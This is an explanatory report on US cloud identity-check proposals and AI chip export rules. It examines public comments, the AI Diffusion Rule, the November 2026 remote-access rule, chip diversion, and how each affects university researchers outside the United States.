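The department received 522 comments, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). Universities and open-source groups are hard to find among the commenters, though with so many submissions some may well have written. The closest to an academic comment came from Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), two analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who wrote about hackers and allied governments rather than campus users.

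Feldgoise and Dohmen supported the identity checks as a first step, while accepting that hackers could move to foreign clouds. The Institute for Security and Technology was more sceptical in *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* (2024), because an attacker could have an American open the account, or invent an American and sign up from a U.S. network address. The institute wanted the exemption route, in which providers watch for abuse, to become the normal one. A student abroad would probably prefer that to filling in an identity form, although a provider looking for anomalies might suspend the student's account if it sat idle and then suddenly ran at full load.

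The Internet Infrastructure Coalition quoted a presidential advisory committee's 2023 conclusion that identity checks were unlikely to reduce abuse. But the committee also said nobody had briefed it on a rigorous study of the trade-offs, so its conclusion was expert judgement rather than a research finding. A check might still slow ordinary criminals and leave investigators a record, even if a foreign intelligence service got round it. Nobody seems to have measured these benefits either, which makes it hard to justify refusing accounts to legitimate researchers.

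The Consumer Choice Center objected in *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) that a rule aimed at foreigners would collect Americans' details too. The draft's preamble supports this, since providers would gather basic data from every applicant and verify only the foreign ones. The centre also warned of leaks and hacks. The draft would make providers restrict access to the records and protect them, for example with encryption, but collecting the data would still create a risk of leaks. CDT (2024), a digital-rights group, also asked the department to change the proposal on privacy grounds.

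The Consumer Choice Center added that police can already get customer records with a warrant. The department answers that a warrant is little use if a reseller never recorded who the customer was. Under the identity checks, the records would stay with the provider, and the department would routinely receive descriptions of procedures and counts of unverified accounts. But the AI reports would send a named customer's details to the government. SIIA argued that the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, forbids this without legal process, so the privacy case against the AI reports is stronger.

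The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) disputed that cybersecurity depends on making people disclose personal information. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition was particularly worried about people under repressive governments who use American services because they can use them privately. Someone studying censorship from inside such a country would have far more to lose from a leak than a student fine-tuning a chatbot.

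Feldgoise and Dohmen wanted the department to hold back the AI reports until allied governments adopted similar rules, because foreign developers could otherwise avoid reporting by leaving American clouds. That could take a long time, and the US government would get no reports in the meantime. They also thought the definition was too broad, because most recent language models can write code and so have "potential capabilities" for cyberattacks. The coalition added that providers cannot see what customers run, so they would have to treat every foreign customer with an AI model as reportable.

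Feldgoise and Dohmen recommended a compute threshold, which would deal with much of this. They noted, as did Egan and Heim, that developers could try to evade it by splitting a run between several cloud companies. Even so, a threshold would keep small academic projects out of the reports.

### An unfinished rule

In a copy from March 2025, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. No final version or formal withdrawal appears to have followed.

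Trump's revocation of Biden's order removed the basis for the AI reports and the checks by foreign resellers. It did not affect Executive Order 13984, which the draft regulation cites as its authority. The department could still finish the half of the regulation on identity checks, which would affect the student with one GPU. It would have to remove the AI provisions first, and after nearly three years it might need to ask for comments again. On AI, the government has since turned to export controls, including a November 2026 rule on remote access to chips.

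## How do chip export licences affect researchers outside the United States?

The buyer's location now mostly determines whether a chip order from abroad needs an American licence. Since 19 November 2026, a supplier can ship Nvidia's advanced chips to a university in Switzerland or Kenya without a licence. An order from a university in Singapore or Brazil probably needs one, even for a single server, and an order from a Chinese university needs one wherever the chips are going. An earlier rule, published in January 2025 but never enforced, would have extended the licence requirement to the whole world.

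### How the rules measure chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, measures chips by total processing performance (TPP). This is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

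A chip runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, but each number is half as long, so its total processing performance (TPP) is about the same. For an order or a data centre, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adds up the TPP of all the chips. Unlike a FLOP total, this sum does not depend on how long the chips run.

| Limit or machine | TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
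| --- | --- | --- |
| Server with eight H100s | 127,000 | 8 |
| Remote-access threshold, November 2026 | 12 million | 760 |
| Low-volume exception, 2025, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Alps, the Swiss national supercomputer | 170 million | 10,752 |
| Cap for a middle-tier country, 2025 | 790 million | 50,000 |

A fixed TPP limit allows fewer chips as chips get faster. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so a limit of 12 million TPP allows about 330 of them.

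### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, or the AI Diffusion Rule, in the last days of the Biden administration. It required a licence for advanced AI chips worldwide, with exceptions that varied by country. The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, were in the top tier, which had few restrictions. The bottom tier was Macau and Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, D:5 also included Haiti, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of Congo, so their universities were in the same tier as China's.

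All other countries were in the middle tier, including Switzerland, India and 17 of the EU's 27 members. Each could import 790 million TPP, or twice that if its government reached an agreement with Washington.

Small buyers could get chips without a licence. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* puts the limit at 26.9 million TPP per recipient in a calendar year, across any number of shipments. The White House equated this to roughly 1,700 advanced chips, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports. The White House also said that most orders, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations, would fall below the limit and would not count towards a country's cap.

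That was true for an ordinary lab, because the exception would have covered more than 200 eight-chip servers a year and the median paper in the study by Hao and colleagues used four GPUs.

The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with at least 10^26 operations. It did not cover open weights, so a researcher in Delhi could still have downloaded Llama. The control would have affected foreign academics only if an American company wanted to give them a closed model's weights, for instance so they could study its internal workings. According to Anthropic's figures, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained with too little compute to fall under the control.

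### Would Alps have fitted the exception?

Alps, the machine on which the Swiss team trained Apertus, has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, each with the same TPP as an H100:

10,752 × 15,800 ≈ 170 million TPP

The Alps supercomputer has more than six times the processing power that could be imported in a year under the licence exception. Alps was already running when the rule came out, but the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre would have had to spread deliveries of a similar machine over seven calendar years or apply for a licence. A licensed purchase would have used more than a fifth of Switzerland's cap. Even the 4,096 GPUs used for Apertus, about 65 million TPP, would have taken three calendar years to import under the exception.

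The exception also favoured separate clusters over shared ones, because ten universities buying individually could have imported ten times as much as one national centre serving all ten. The White House's assurance was therefore true for labs and departments, but not for the large shared machines that public projects like Apertus need.

Governments objected as soon as the rule appeared. The European Commission complained that it restricted only some member states, and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States rather than a security risk. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also describes protests from industry and American allies.

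### Eighteen months without enforcement

Exporters were due to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule, would not enforce it in the meantime, and would issue a replacement "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. But a press release cannot repeal a regulation, so the rule formally remained in the regulations.

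BIS sent a replacement rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) quotes an agenda in which officials had promised "a more streamlined framework" for exporting American AI technology.

Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the press release was a rule. If so, the Congressional Review Act would have required the Commerce Department to submit it to Congress. The GAO issued its decision in May 2026, but the law firm Pillsbury said companies still had to judge for themselves how much legal risk to take.

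One older requirement remained in force throughout. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) explains that exporters needed a licence for any buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the chips were going. An order from Xiamen University's campus in Malaysia, for example, would probably count as Chinese.

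BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so the rule's burden on research is largely hypothetical. The uncertainty may have discouraged some suppliers from selling to foreign universities, but nobody seems to have documented a case.

### Chips for five countries

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, repealed the worldwide licence requirement. Morrison Foerster notes that it also ended the control on model weights. Switzerland can now order a successor to its Alps supercomputer without an American licence.

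BIS has replaced worldwide licensing with licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It considers these countries to have a high risk of diversion, which means buyers passing chips on to someone who could not have bought them legally. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also restores earlier licence requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5.

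Oman is in Country Group D:4, along with much of the Middle East. Suppliers already needed a licence to ship advanced chips there in 2024, so licensing may have contributed to the shortage that the Omani researcher described to Khandelwal and colleagues.

In the five new countries, companies headquartered in the United States don't need a licence, provided that BIS gets monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Amazon can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a supplier needs one to sell a cluster to the University of Malaya. The university's researchers could rent from Amazon, but at the prices Khandelwal and colleagues found, renting would cost over three times as much as buying.

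The low-volume exception is probably gone too. BIS says it is rescinding the worldwide requirement and the "other regulatory changes" that the Diffusion Rule made, which included this exception. Morrison Foerster reports that the new rule removes "a number of license exceptions" but keeps the one for chip manufacturing. If the low-volume exception is gone, a department in Jakarta that orders one eight-chip server must wait for its supplier to get a licence. Under the Diffusion Rule, it could have bought 200 such servers a year without a licence, so the new rule would be stricter than the old one for small labs in these five countries.

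### Renting chips from abroad

The other half of the November rule covers cloud computing. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network is not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import H100s could therefore legally rent them in Malaysia.

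Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if they know it will give customers based in D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP. BIS will decide applications case by case. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator may need the licence. Those already serving such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get one. Recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

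Twelve million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s, is a lot by academic standards. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would take about a year to perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The rule depends on where an organisation has its headquarters, not on a person's nationality. A Chinese doctoral student using the National University of Singapore's own cluster does not count as a Chinese customer, but a university in Beijing renting time on the same machine might.

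### What remains unclear

BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, but the rule is already in force. Several points matter to universities.

BIS's summary of the rule refers to "companies" headquartered in D:5 countries, but its detailed description of the control uses "entity". That word certainly includes universities, which are not normally companies. The older licence requirement for chip shipments also uses "entity", so a data centre would be taking a risk if it assumed that the rule does not cover Chinese universities.

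It is unclear whether the 12 million TPP threshold applies to each customer or to all D:5 customers together. Morrison Foerster describes it as an aggregate for a data centre or a group of linked ones, and suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves D:5 customers from the rest, which points towards a combined total. If so, a data centre that already rents 755 H100s to Chinese companies would cross the threshold by renting one eight-chip server to a university in Wuhan, and the easiest way to stay below it would be to refuse the university.

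Shared academic machines raise a similar problem. The control covers "access" to computing power, and a collaborator in Beijing with a login on Alps could, in principle, use far more than 760 GPUs. Counting only the chips reserved for that collaborator would solve the problem, but a cautious supercomputing centre might still withhold the login. Universities that pool clusters also need to know whether they are operating "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data.

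BIS's summary of the exemption for American organisations refers only to "companies" headquartered in the United States, which leaves a small doubt about whether it covers the research centre that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs in Singapore. Morrison Foerster describes the exemption as covering American-headquartered end users, which would probably include the centre.

### China's own universities

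The US government has relaxed one control on chip exports to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a final rule published on 15 January, introduced case-by-case review of licence applications for some chips. BIS had previously presumed it would refuse these applications. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* gives the limits as 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, and Nvidia's H200 falls within them.

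A Chinese university could therefore apply through a supplier, but the conditions are strict. Pillsbury reports that a laboratory in the United States must test a sample of the chips, and that total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to American customers. The buyer also needs know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips, which would be awkward for a university cluster that hundreds of students and outside collaborators log in to.

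The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The Act would give BIS explicit legal authority over remote use of controlled chips, including cloud access, but it does not appear to have become law. Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, reported in November that lawmakers were trying to add several export-control measures to the annual defence bill.

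### Diversion and its price

The case for licensing rests on evidence that restricted chips have reached China in large numbers. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that China has received more than 1.5 gigawatts of them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If they use as much power per chip as the 20,000-chip supercomputer that Sastry and colleagues described, that would be about 1.2 million H100s, or enough for more than a hundred machines the size of Alps. This is one firm's estimate, but even a tenth as many chips would be significant.

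In November the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and six affiliates over concerns that they had diverted AI chips to China (Shilov, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*). Renting computing power remotely was an even simpler way round the controls because it required no smuggling. BIS (2026) says the November rule is meant to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions, and warns that Chinese access to large amounts of computing power could help develop weapons and conduct cyberattacks.

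These are good reasons to check large orders and rentals, but weaker reasons to require a licence for a single server going to a university in Bangkok. Smugglers could exploit a low-volume exception by setting up shell buyers. The old limit of 1,700 chips made that worthwhile, because a dozen buyers could have obtained 20,000 chips a year. With a limit of 64 chips, smugglers would need more than 300 buyers to get as many, and the exception would still cover nearly every lab in the surveys by Khandelwal and colleagues and by Hao and colleagues.

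Singapore's government defended the country as a trusted business hub and said it did not condone companies using their links to Singapore to evade other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reported that the government was still assessing the rules' impact. Experts told CNA that the restrictions could damage Southeast Asia's reputation and dampen its AI ambitions (*US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, 2026).

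Universities could also lose out indirectly if the controls work. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek release some of the best open-weight models. With less computing power for training, they may release fewer or weaker ones, which would affect labs everywhere, including those in the United States. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese companies may instead move training back to China and use foreign data centres to run finished models, which would reduce the effect.

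### Missing measurements

No study appears to have measured how chip licensing affects researchers' access to computing power or what they publish. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule, but that figure covers commercial contracts and does not show how many university orders suppliers have delayed or turned down.

The November rule is too new to have affected published research. A study could measure how long universities in Singapore and Malaysia wait for chips before and after the rule, and compare the change with that in a country without the new requirement, such as the Philippines. Delivery records would be better evidence than published papers, which seldom state how many GPUs the researchers used. The older controls on China and the Middle East have had more time to take effect, but a study of them would have to separate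 the effect of licensing from the effects of price and local investment.
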